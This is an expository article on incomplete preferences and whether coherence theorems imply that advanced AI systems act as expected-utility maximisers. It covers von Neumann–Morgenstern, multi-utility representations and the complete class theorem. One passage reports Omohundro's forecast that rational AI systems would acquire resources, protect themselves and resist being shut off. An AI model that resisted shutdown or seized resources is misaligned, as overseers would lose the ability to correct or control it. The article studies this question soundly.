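# Incomplete preferences and the coherence theorems: when a partial order over outcomes still counts as expected-utility maximisation

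## Preferences, gaps and the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. In its standard model, expected-utility maximisation, the agent assigns a number (a utility) to every possible outcome, weights each number by the probability of that outcome, and takes the option with the largest total. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the model excludes agents that can neither rank two options nor call them equal. Such agents have incomplete preferences, as people seem to fairly often when comparing careers or houses, for example.

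Incomplete preferences matter outside philosophy because of an argument about how capable AI systems will act. The argument is that any agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser will in some situations follow a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed, so a sufficiently capable AI system will come to act as an expected-utility maximiser. Researchers disagree about whether this argument works for agents with incomplete preferences.

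### What a gap is

The definitions all start from one relation. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when it holds A to be at least as good as B. For any pair, A ≽ B may or may not hold, and so may B ≽ A, which leaves four possible attitudes:

| | B ≽ A | not B ≽ A |
|---|---|---|
| **A ≽ B** | indifference, A ~ B | strict preference for A, A ≻ B |
| **not A ≽ B** | strict preference for B, B ≻ A | preferential gap, A ∥ B |

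Completeness is the axiom that a preference ranking has no gaps. A transitive ranking that may have gaps is a partial order (strictly a preorder, if it also allows ties between distinct options).

A gap looks a lot like indifference, since both are symmetric and both leave the agent free to pick either option. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines taking an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and relabelling all its indifferences as gaps. The new agent would be no easier to exploit than the old one, and the two would be equivalent for practical purposes. So unless gaps differ from indifference in some practical way, completeness is an empty requirement.

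Indifference and a preferential gap differ in how they respond to a small improvement. A+ denotes a slightly better version of A (a sweetening) and A- a slightly worse one (a souring). The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), gives two examples. In the first, the options are two pots, C and D, each holding ten dollar bills. If a bill is added to C, the agent prefers C+ to D, and if a bill is removed, it prefers D to C-. Since every such change creates a preference, the agent was indifferent between C and D. In the second example, A is a Fabergé egg, B is the return of the agent's long-lost wedding album, and the agent prefers neither. The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but it may still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album. If so, it had a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

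If an agent's weak preferences are transitive and it is indifferent between A and B, it must strictly prefer A+, a sweetened version of A, to B. Suppose A ~ B and A+ ≻ A. Then A+ ≽ A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So A+ ≻ B.

Philosophers discussed this pattern before it came up in the AI debate. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes someone who prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, has no preference between A and B, and still has none between A+ and B or between A and B+. Hare's case is symmetrical, since the gap survives a small change to either option. Gustafsson stipulates only that a gap survives at least some souring of at least one option. If every souring broke it, he would treat the agent as indifferent between the two. He then assumes, as a substantive requirement of rationality, that whatever perplexity lets the gap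 survive sourings of one option also lets it survive sourings of the other.

Having to choose between A and B doesn't make an agent's preferences complete. Thornley argues that an agent can pick arbitrarily when it has a preferential gap, just as it can when it is indifferent, so wavering between A and B doesn't establish indifference. Only the agent's response to slightly improved ("sweetened") or worsened ("soured") versions of the options distinguishes the two cases. This test is harder to apply in practice. Someone who stays undecided after a dollar is added to one option may have a gap, or may have a definite ranking they haven't worked out yet. Choices are evidence about preferences, but a handful of them won't always show which is true.

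### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility model. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. There are four axioms, covering all lotteries X, Y and Z:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
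|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Weak preference carries along a chain. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves a strict preference as it was. | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z |
| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always decides the matter. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1, pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z |

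Independence is the axiom people most famously break. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with an adapted version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip that pays nothing if lost, so independence requires anyone who prefers the $1 million option in the first pair to prefer it in the second.

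The theorem, for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all X and Y,

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P(o in X)·u(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y)·u(o),

where the sums run over outcomes o. The function is unique up to a choice of zero and unit. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, changes nothing about the preferences.

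To construct the utility function, suppose the agent has a best outcome b and a worst outcome w, and strictly prefers b to w. For each outcome o, the axioms imply that there is exactly one probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting o for sure and the lottery pb + (1−p)w. That probability serves as u(o). Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching mix of b and w, which reduces the lottery to an overall chance of b, equal to its expected utility. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, the first step can fail, because there may be a range of probabilities for which the agent cannot rank o against the mix, and its preferences don't single out one number in that range.

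The theorem is an "if and only if", so no utility function represents the preferences of an agent with even one gap. In the example of the egg and the album, suppose that A+ ≻ A, that B is in a gap with both, and that some u represents these preferences.

1. The agent strictly prefers neither A nor B, so neither has the higher utility, and u(A) = u(B).
2. The agent strictly prefers neither A+ nor B, so in the same way u(A+) = u(B).
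3. Hence u(A+) = u(A). But A+ ≻ A requires u(A+) > u(A), a contradiction.

A utility function with u(A) = 1 and u(A+) = 2 respects the agent's one strict preference, whatever value it assigns to B. But every value of u(B) adds a preference or an indifference that the agent lacks. If u(B) = 1.5, for instance, the album ranks above the egg and below the egg with a dollar.

### The coherence argument

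The theorem by itself gives no reason to expect that any particular agent will satisfy the axioms. Steve Omohundro, who ran a company working on self-improving AI, tried to supply one in a September 2007 talk (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). He said that one can hardly insist that an AI system with a complicated history will obey a list of axioms, and that showing the system is worse off if it doesn't is a much stronger argument. He used the word "vulnerabilities" for ways of using up resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. His example is a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles. Evolution removes such loops only in situations that actually arise, and Omohundro remembered a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection in a car bumper. He argued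 that a self-improving system would look for its vulnerabilities in advance and remove them. He also described vulnerabilities in betting, where a bookie wins however the wheel spins, and then stated a theorem that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent". The mathematics is in the appendix of a companion paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007).

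Yudkowsky later popularised the argument, framing it in terms of dominated strategies. He opens with a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and who pays a penny to end up with the slice he started with. From such cases he generalises to a large family of "coherence theorems", which he compares to spotlights all shining on the same mathematical structure. He describes his own demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result in statistics, as an actual coherence theorem.

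Thornley sets out the argument in a form that is easier to assess. Here, a plan is dominated if the agent strictly prefers the result of another plan it could have followed.

1. Unless an agent is representable as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated plans. (Coherence theorems are supposed to establish this.)
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated plans.
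3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

Thornley argues against premise 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated plans, and he argues that the other results people cite either concern only beliefs or assume completeness from the start. A commenter on his post found this perverse, replying that coherence theorems do exist, since these are real theorems about agents that are coherent in some sense, and that hardly anyone thinks they prove that every advanced AI must be an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley answered that he was happy to drop the word "coherence". He denies even the weak claim that every agent without a representing utility function follows a dominated plan in at least one situation. Whether that claim is true seems to matter much more than the label.

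In the pizza case, Yudkowsky counts six consistent orderings of three toppings, and adds in a footnote that there are more if ties are possible. Allowing ties brings the count to 13. Allowing gaps as well brings it to 29 transitive rankings, none of which contains a cycle of strict preferences, so the penny-losing loop gives no reason to reject the 16 incomplete ones. Thornley finds the same mistake in Omohundro's paper, which he reads as treating any transitive relation as a total order. If premise 1 is true, a gap must be enough to expose an agent to a dominated plan even when its preferences are otherwise in order. The main attempts to show this are money pumps, sequences of offers that can leave an agent with something worse than it could have kept. Gustafsson builds one against gaps, but his conclusion is about what rationality requires of an agent, not about what a future AI system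 will be like.

### What "counts as" maximising

Another difficulty with premise 1 and the conclusion is that "representable as maximising expected utility" can mean at least three things. Whether a partial order qualifies depends on which meaning is intended.

In the representation sense, an agent maximises expected utility if there is a single utility function that, for any X and Y, gives X at least as much expected utility as Y exactly when the agent weakly prefers X to Y. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses this sense. By the three-line proof, an agent with a preference gap does not maximise expected utility in this sense, however sensibly it behaves.

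The single-choice sense is far weaker, requiring only that some utility function makes the given choice optimal. If the agent with the egg and the album takes the album, any function with u(B) > u(A) will do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as he can. As a result, Robert funds everything costing under $500,000 per life saved and nothing costing over $600,000, with no options in between. An observer can read him as pricing a life at $510,000, or equally at $590,000. Yudkowsky stresses that this does not show that Robert has any such number in mind.

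Without some restriction on the utility functions, the single-choice sense is trivial. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above all others. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, discusses Rohin Shah's use of this point, with the example of a creature that only twitches. The sense is no longer trivial if the function has to respect the agent's own strict preferences, because no such function makes it optimal to take the egg when the egg and a dollar are on offer.

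In the predictive sense, an agent maximises expected utility only if a single function predicts its choices across many menus and starting points. An agent can pass the single-choice test every time and still fail this one. Take an agent that keeps whatever it holds unless offered something it strictly prefers. Holding the egg, it refuses the album, which requires u(A) ≥ u(B). Holding the album, it refuses the egg with a dollar, which requires u(B) ≥ u(A+). Together these give u(A) ≥ u(A+). But when it holds the egg, it reliably accepts the egg with a dollar, which requires u(A+) > u(A). No single function of the outcomes therefore fits all three choices, although each choice fits some function on its own.

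One could still fit a utility function to these choices by distinguishing outcomes more finely, so that "the egg, having started with the egg" and "the egg, having started with the album" have different utilities. Gustafsson objects to doing this without limit, because any sequence of choices would then be compatible with rationality. His rule is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Finer distinctions also make an agent harder to predict, because its earlier choices don't constrain the utilities that each new starting point introduces.

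Omohundro wanted to use the theorem to forecast behaviour. He expected almost any rational system to acquire resources and protect itself, and thought even a chess program would try to stop people from shutting it off. These forecasts concern situations the system has not yet met, so they depend on the claim in its predictive sense. A utility function fitted to a single past choice would not support them.

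## How a partial order corresponds to a set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" that treating their own completeness axiom as valid was an appropriate or even convenient idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). They also allowed that a person might be unable to say either which of two options he prefers or that they are equally desirable (quoted in Sauro, 2017, *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*). They thought it was "a question of fact" how real this possibility is. The mathematician Robert Aumann thought all the expected-utility axioms described people poorly, but completeness was the only one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how a rational agent ought to be.

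If an agent's preferences have even one gap, no single utility function represents them. One can either weaken the requirements on the function, as Aumann did, or use several functions.

### Aumann's one-way function

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does without completeness. Write Eu(X) for the expected utility of lottery X under the function u. Aumann looked for a function that respects the agent's preferences in one direction:

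if X ≻ Y, then Eu(X) > Eu(Y), and if X ~ Y, then Eu(X) = Eu(Y).

The converse can fail. The function that gave the egg (A) a utility of 1, the egg with a dollar (A+) 2 and the album (B) 1.5 is one-way in this sense. A+ and B both have higher utilities than A, but the agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and A. Someone who knew only the function couldn't tell these two cases apart.

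Aumann also assumed a weak form of continuity. If the agent strictly prefers every mixture of X and Y to Z, however small the share of X, then it does not strictly prefer Z to Y. In a 1964 correction, also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, he reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or if the continuity assumption is stronger. As McCarthy and colleagues note, he had also shown that the weak assumption doesn't guarantee a one-way function when the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions.

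A one-way utility function is useful in the coherence debate because an agent that maximises one never takes an option when it strictly prefers another on the same menu. It is much less useful for describing the agent's preferences, because it ranks every pair of options, including pairs that the agent's preferences leave unranked.

### The Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok theorem

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a result that runs in both directions. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, present it as what remains of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem after one deletes completeness. The remaining conditions are these:

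| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Preorder | X ≽ X, and if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | For 0 < p < 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z |
| Continuity | If Xₙ ≽ Yₙ for every n, and the lotteries Xₙ and Yₙ converge to X and Y, then X ≽ Y |

An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all X and Y,

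X ≽ Y exactly when Eu(X) ≥ Eu(Y) for every u in U.

The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes, as well as any infinite set that forms a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from zero to a million dollars. In the infinite case, the functions in U are continuous and U is compact.

If U has one member, this is the ordinary expected-utility model. If it has more, the agent is indifferent between X and Y when every function gives them equal expected utility. It strictly prefers X when every function ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks it higher. There is a gap between X and Y when one function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), which applies the model to a group of people and a social planner, describes an agent with such a gap as reserving judgement.

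### A worked example

Suppose the agent with the egg and the album can't put an exact price on the album. At most it is worth three dollars more than the egg, and at least it is worth two dollars less. (The range is small only to keep the arithmetic easy.) With the egg at zero and a dollar worth one unit, two functions are enough to represent this:

| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
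| u₂ | 0 | 1 | −2 |

A lottery that gives A+ with probability q, B with probability r and A otherwise has expected utility q + 3r under u₁ and q − 2r under u₂. Here are the three sure things and three lotteries, K, M and N:

| Lottery | Chance of A | Chance of A+ | Chance of B | Eu₁ | Eu₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| M | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
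| N | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A+ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The agent ranks eight of the fifteen pairs. It prefers A+ to N, M, K and A; N to M, K and A; and M to A. The other seven pairs are gaps. B is in a gap with every other outcome because it has the highest value under u₁ and the lowest under u₂, and K is in a gap with both A and M.

A lottery that includes an unranked outcome can still be ranked against others. N gives a one-in-ten chance of the album, but the agent prefers N to getting the egg for certain, because the chance of an extra dollar makes up for the album even at its lowest valuation. If a move from one lottery to another adds probability r of the album, the agent weakly prefers the new lottery only if the move also adds at least probability 2r of A+. If the move removes probability r of the album, it must add at least probability 3r of A+. The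 move from M to N adds just enough A+ to meet the first requirement.

Averaging u₁ and u₂ gives a one-way function of Aumann's kind, with the album at 0.5. It preserves all eight strict preferences and also fills all seven gaps, ranking six of the pairs and tying the other (B and M).

The agent in this example satisfies the continuity condition in the Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok theorem but violates the older von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom. The agent prefers N to M and M to A, so the axiom requires it to prefer some mixture of N and A to M. But N and M tie under u₂ and A is lower, so even a tiny chance of A puts the mixture below M under u₂, and the agent therefore prefers no such mixture to M.

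Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, showed that the conflict is general. If nontrivial preferences satisfy independence and any two of completeness, a closedness form of continuity and an Archimedean axiom, they also satisfy the third. The working paper *Continuity and Completeness under Risk* (2010) uses an Archimedean axiom slightly stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It requires that if X ≻ Y, then for any lottery Z, some mixture of X with Z is strictly better than Y. Nontrivial incomplete preferences that satisfy independence therefore can't satisfy both continuity conditions.

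Assuming continuity seems a fairly small concession. Hara and colleagues describe it as a regularity condition that nobody can test empirically, and a finite record of choices could never show that no mixture, however close to N, is better than M. Still, dropping completeness from the usual axioms doesn't produce a single theory. Sauro compared six axiom systems that are equivalent for complete preferences and found that, without completeness, they form a hierarchy in which some are more restrictive than others. Some of the systems indirectly reintroduce completeness, depending on which preferences a person states.

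### Why the theorem holds

The proof represents preferences geometrically, using a method that McCarthy and colleagues trace in this setting to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998). With finitely many outcomes, a lottery is a list of probabilities, and we can subtract one list from another.

1. Only the difference between two lotteries matters. Suppose X − Y = k(Z − W) for some positive k. Then X + kW = Y + kZ, so mixing X with W in proportions 1 to k gives the same lottery as mixing Y with Z in those proportions. By independence, X ≽ Y exactly when the mixture of X and W is weakly better than the mixture of Y and W. The first of these is also the mixture of Y and Z. So, by independence again, X ≽ Y exactly when Z ≽ W.
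2. Call X − Y, and any positive multiple of it, a favoured direction when X ≽ Y. If X ≽ Y and Z ≽ W, then ½X + ½Z ≽ ½Y + ½Z ≽ ½Y + ½W. So the sum of two favoured directions is also a favoured direction, and the favoured directions together form what mathematicians call a convex cone.
3. Continuity makes the cone closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary.
4. Now take a pair for which X ≽ Y is false. The direction X − Y lies outside the cone. A standard result, the separating hyperplane theorem, supplies a flat surface through the origin with the cone on one side and X − Y strictly on the other. A list of numbers, one for each outcome, defines that surface, and the list is a utility function u. Under it, Eu(Z) ≥ Eu(W) whenever Z ≽ W, but Eu(X) < Eu(Y).
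5. Let U contain one such function for every weak preference the agent lacks. If X ≽ Y, every function in U puts X at least as high as Y. If not, at least one function in U puts X lower.

In the worked example, the cone is a wedge. Along one edge, u₂ is constant and each unit of album probability added comes with two units of A+. Along the other, u₁ is constant and each unit of album probability removed comes with three units of A+. According to Nau (2006), *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, adding completeness widens the cone to a half-space and shrinks the set of utility functions to one.

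*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) shows that lotteries aren't essential. It builds the cone from trades between options, treating a move from one option to another as a formal difference, so the agent never has to evaluate a gamble. With finitely many options, the cone is automatically closed, and one option is weakly better than another exactly when every admissible utility function ranks it at least as high. The result needs no continuity axiom. For the choice between egg, sweetened egg and album, u₁ and u₂ still represent the preferences, though without gambles any number above 1 could replace the 3 and any number below 0 could replace the −2.

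### How far the set is unique

Many different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, follows Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in stating exactly which sets do so when there are finitely or countably many outcomes. We can enlarge a set by multiplying its members by positive numbers, adding constants to them, adding them to one another and taking limits. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when this process turns them into the same larger set. That larger set contains every utility function that never goes against one of the agent's weak preferences.

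In the example, any function with A at 0, A+ at 1 and the album somewhere between −2 and 3 is a weighted average of u₁ and u₂, so adding it to the set doesn't change the agent's preferences. Adding a function with the same values for A and A+ but the album at 4 would turn the agent's preference for A+ over N into a gap, because N would have an expected utility of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 under that function, more than A+'s 1.

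The number of functions in the set is therefore not a fact about the agent. Their relative scale isn't either, because u₁ together with 100u₂ represents the same preferences as u₁ together with u₂. Since an agent's preferences don't fix how much weight one function should get against another, anyone who wants to add or average the functions has to get the weights from somewhere else.

Hara and colleagues picture the agent as several rational "selves" and say it prefers X to Y only if every self does. The picture is helpful, but a thousand selves could represent the same preferences as two, so it would be a mistake to treat the selves as the agent's internal parts. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) offers another reading, in which the partial order contains only the preferences a person feels confident about. When she has to choose, she may complete the order, for example by valuing each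 lottery at the lowest certain amount that any utility function in the set treats as equivalent to it. In the worked example, u₂ always gives the lower amount, so an agent that was cautious in this way would behave exactly as if u₂ were its only utility function.

### Where sets of real-valued functions fail

The theorem requires continuity, which some quite intelligible preferences lack. For example, an agent with lexicographic preferences might care first about its chance of survival and consider money only when the chances are equal. No set of real-valued utility functions represents these preferences. Suppose a set U did. For every n, the agent prefers an extra 1/n chance of survival with one dollar less to its present position, so every u in U must rank that package at least as high as the present position. As n grows, the extra chance shrinks towards zero, so in the limit every u must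 rank losing a dollar for no gain at least as high as keeping it. The agent would then weakly prefer to lose the dollar, which it does not. Its preferences are complete, so the representation fails only because they are not continuous.

Melvin Hausner and James Wendel showed in 1952 that lists of numbers, rather than single numbers, can represent complete preferences like these. The lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry where they differ. Hara and colleagues extend the result to incomplete preferences. More generally, any preorder that satisfies independence still has its cone, because the first two steps of the cone proof did not use continuity. It therefore has a single utility function whose values are vectors, and the cone determines which vectors are at least as good as which. McCarthy and colleagues note that von Neumann and Morgenstern had envisaged such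 a function but did not develop it.

A set of real-valued functions can also fail to represent preferences that satisfy a reasonable form of continuity. McCarthy and colleagues study mixture spaces, which are collections whose members can be mixed in any proportions. Lotteries are the main example. They assume independence and a stronger relative of Aumann's condition, under which an agent that strictly prefers every mixture of X and Y to Z, however small the share of X, must weakly prefer Y to Z. This condition is necessary for a set of real-valued functions to represent the preferences, and it is also sufficient when the space has countably many dimensions. But every space with uncountably many dimensions has a preference order that meets the condition and can't be represented by any such set.

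Their counterexample, which adapts a construction by Victor Klee, goes roughly like this. There is one special direction and uncountably many others. For every finite group of n other directions, the agent favours the special direction plus 1/n² times the sum of the group, but it doesn't favour the special direction alone. Any utility function that respects these preferences must stay within some fixed bound on infinitely many of the other directions, because there are uncountably many of them. For groups drawn from those directions, the added term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the function can't give the special direction a negative value. Every admissible function therefore supports favouring the special direction alone, which the agent does not do.

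Leonetti proved a similar result for ordinary lotteries, each with finitely many possible outcomes, settling a question that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had left open. If the set of outcomes is finite or countable, the theorem holds for every such preference order that meets a natural continuity condition. If the set is uncountable, it fails for some of them. The original theorem still holds for compact spaces because it assumes a stronger form of continuity. McCarthy and colleagues also showed that a weaker requirement than countable dimension is enough. In effect, there must be a countable list of preferences that includes, for each preference the agent has, one whose difference in value is not infinitely smaller. None of these difficulties arises for an agent with finitely many outcomes.

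### Gaps in belief and gaps in taste

So far the agent has known all the probabilities, and its gaps have come from its utilities. An agent can also have gaps because it doesn't know how likely things are. Suppose it cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and puts the chance of rain somewhere between 30% and 60%. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth between 30 and 60 cents to it. The agent prefers the ticket to 25 cents and prefers 70 cents to the ticket, but it has a gap between the ticket and 50 cents. One utility function and a set of probability distributions represent these preferences. The agent weakly prefers X to Y when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every distribution in the set. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this model in 1986.

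If the forecast gave an exact chance of rain and the agent accepted it, the agent could rank the ticket against 50 cents. It still could not rank the egg against the album, because that comparison doesn't depend on any probability. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) characterises the model with one belief and many tastes. It then shows that, given independence and continuity, a form of partial completeness identifies the agents that are indecisive only in beliefs or only in tastes.

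Some evidence suggests that people have gaps in belief. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed decision tasks in which certain patterns of choice fit Bewley's model but not models that assume completeness. They report evidence for incomplete preferences about an event with unknown odds.

A set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function, is the natural way to represent an agent that is unsure about both probabilities and utilities. But averaging two pairs can make an outcome's utility depend on the state of the world, even when it doesn't in either pair. Suppose utility runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and the set contains two pairs. In the first, the chance of rain is 20% and the album has utility 0. In the second, the chance of rain is 80% and the album has utility 1. Expected utility is calculated from probability times utility,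 so these products are what we average. For the album in the rain, the product is 0 in the first pair and 0.8 in the second, which averages to 0.4. For the album in dry weather, it is 0 and 0.2, which averages to 0.1. The average chance of each kind of weather is 50%, and dividing by this gives the album a utility of 0.8 in the rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

A set of pairs therefore need not be convex. The average of two members can fall outside it, so the separation argument in step 4 no longer applies directly. For finitely many states and outcomes, Nau first allows utilities to vary with the state of the world, which gives a convex set to which the cone method applies. The usual axiom for ruling out state-dependent utilities is too weak when preferences are incomplete, since it ensures only that the set contains at least one genuine pair. Nau strengthens the axiom, and the preferences then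 correspond to the genuine pairs in the convex set. Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*, characterises the models with many beliefs and many tastes, and with one belief and many tastes, starting from weak preference, where earlier work had started from strict preference. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) applies the finite-dimensional multi-utility theorem to preferences over acts in a quantum setting.

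### What choices reveal

An agent may settle a gap as arbitrarily as it settles a tie, so a single choice won't show which it had. For software that acts on a user's behalf, Sauro adds the option of putting off the decision and asking the user, besides choosing either item or flipping a coin. If an agent does this with gaps but not with ties, observers can tell the two apart.

An agent that must choose for itself can still reveal its gaps if the menu varies. Let B+ be the album with a dollar, and suppose the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B but has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album. Offer it these two menus:

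- From {A, A+, B}, it may take A+ or B, but never A.
- From {A+, B, B+}, it may take A+ or B+, but never B.

No single complete ranking allows everything the agent may do on both menus. A ranking that fits the first menu has A+ ~ B, with A below both. Since B+ ≻ B, it also has B+ ≻ A+, which implies that the agent will always take B+ from the second menu, when in fact it sometimes takes A+. A ranking that fits the second menu must have A+ ~ B+, which puts A+ above B and implies that the agent will never take B from the first menu, though it may.

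Two functions do allow it:

| | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

On the first menu, A+ is best under v₁ and B is best under v₂. On the second, A+ is best under v₁ and B+ is best under v₂. The agent might choose any option that is best under one of these functions, or might rule out only options that rank below the same alternative under both. The two procedures allow the same choices on these menus.

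The test can succeed with only two choices. If the agent takes B from the first menu and A+ from the second, a single utility function v would have to satisfy v(B) ≥ v(A+) and v(A+) ≥ v(B+), which contradicts the agent's preference for B+ over B. Each of the other three combinations of choices fits some complete ranking. If an agent settles each gap with a fair coin and faces each menu five times, it has about a 94% chance of taking B at least once from the first menu and A+ at least once from the second.

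An observer can't always tell from these choices whether an agent has gaps. An agent without gaps can still make the pair of choices that suggests one, if its tastes shift from v₂ to v₁ between the menus. Presenting the menus close together makes such a shift less likely but can't rule it out. And if an agent has gaps but always settles them in favour of the egg, these menus can't reveal them, because all its choices fit v₁. Evidence of them would have to come from elsewhere, such as what the agent reports or how its designers built it.

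The set {v₁, v₂} represents the agent's preferences because X ≽ Y holds exactly when both functions assign X at least as much utility as Y. It doesn't follow that the agent maximises v₁, v₂ or any average of them. Each of those functions either ranks one of the egg and the album above the other or assigns them equal utility, but the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. An observer who used only v₁ would never expect the agent to take the album from the first menu, and one who used only v₂ would never expect it to take the egg from the second.

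## When an undominated choice maximises some weighted sum

The risk of following dominated plans might still push an agent with incomplete preferences towards acting as if it had a single utility function. Showing that it does would take a theorem connecting dominance with expected utility. Thornley checked which of the commonly cited theorems concern dominated options and which restrict an agent's preferences.

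| Result | What it establishes | About dominated options? | Restricts preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms exactly when an expected-utility function represents them | No | Only through its axioms |
| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence, with the agent's probabilities worked out from its preferences | No | Only through its axioms |
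| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation theorem of this kind | No | Only through its axioms |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | No | No |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent is open to bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the probability axioms, or when it updates them in a non-standard way | Yes | No |
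| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities, all of them positive | Yes | Assumes completeness and transitivity |

Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem have the same limitation as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. An agent that breaks one of the axioms lacks an expected-utility representation, but the theorems don't show whether or how much breaking the axiom harms the agent.

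Dutch book arguments do involve a sure loss. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells the buyer both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. The loss comes from the buyer's degrees of belief, which add up to 120%, and doesn't depend on how the buyer ranks an egg against an album. The usual argument also assumes that the buyer has one price at which they would buy or sell a given ticket. The agent that valued a rain ticket at anything from 30 to 60 cents has no such price.

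That leaves the complete class theorem, which is the one Yudkowsky cites as an actual coherence theorem.

### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald proved the theorem for statisticians, who must choose a rule for turning data into decisions without knowing the true state of the world. He called a class of rules "complete" if every rule outside it is worse than some rule inside it, which is unrelated to the completeness of preferences. *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* (Chaganty, 1986) sets out the version for finitely many states, using losses where this section uses payoffs.

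Suppose there are n possible states, each of which settles everything the agent is unsure about, including what it will observe. A policy specifies what the agent does after each observation. The policy's payoffs in the n states, measured in utility, form a payoff vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ). One policy statewise dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The agent can also mix policies by choosing between them at random, and a mixture's payoff in each state is the probability-weighted average of the payoffs of its parts. The set V of available payoff vectors is therefore convex, meaning it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members.

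The central claim is that if no vector in V statewise dominates x, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ for every v in V.

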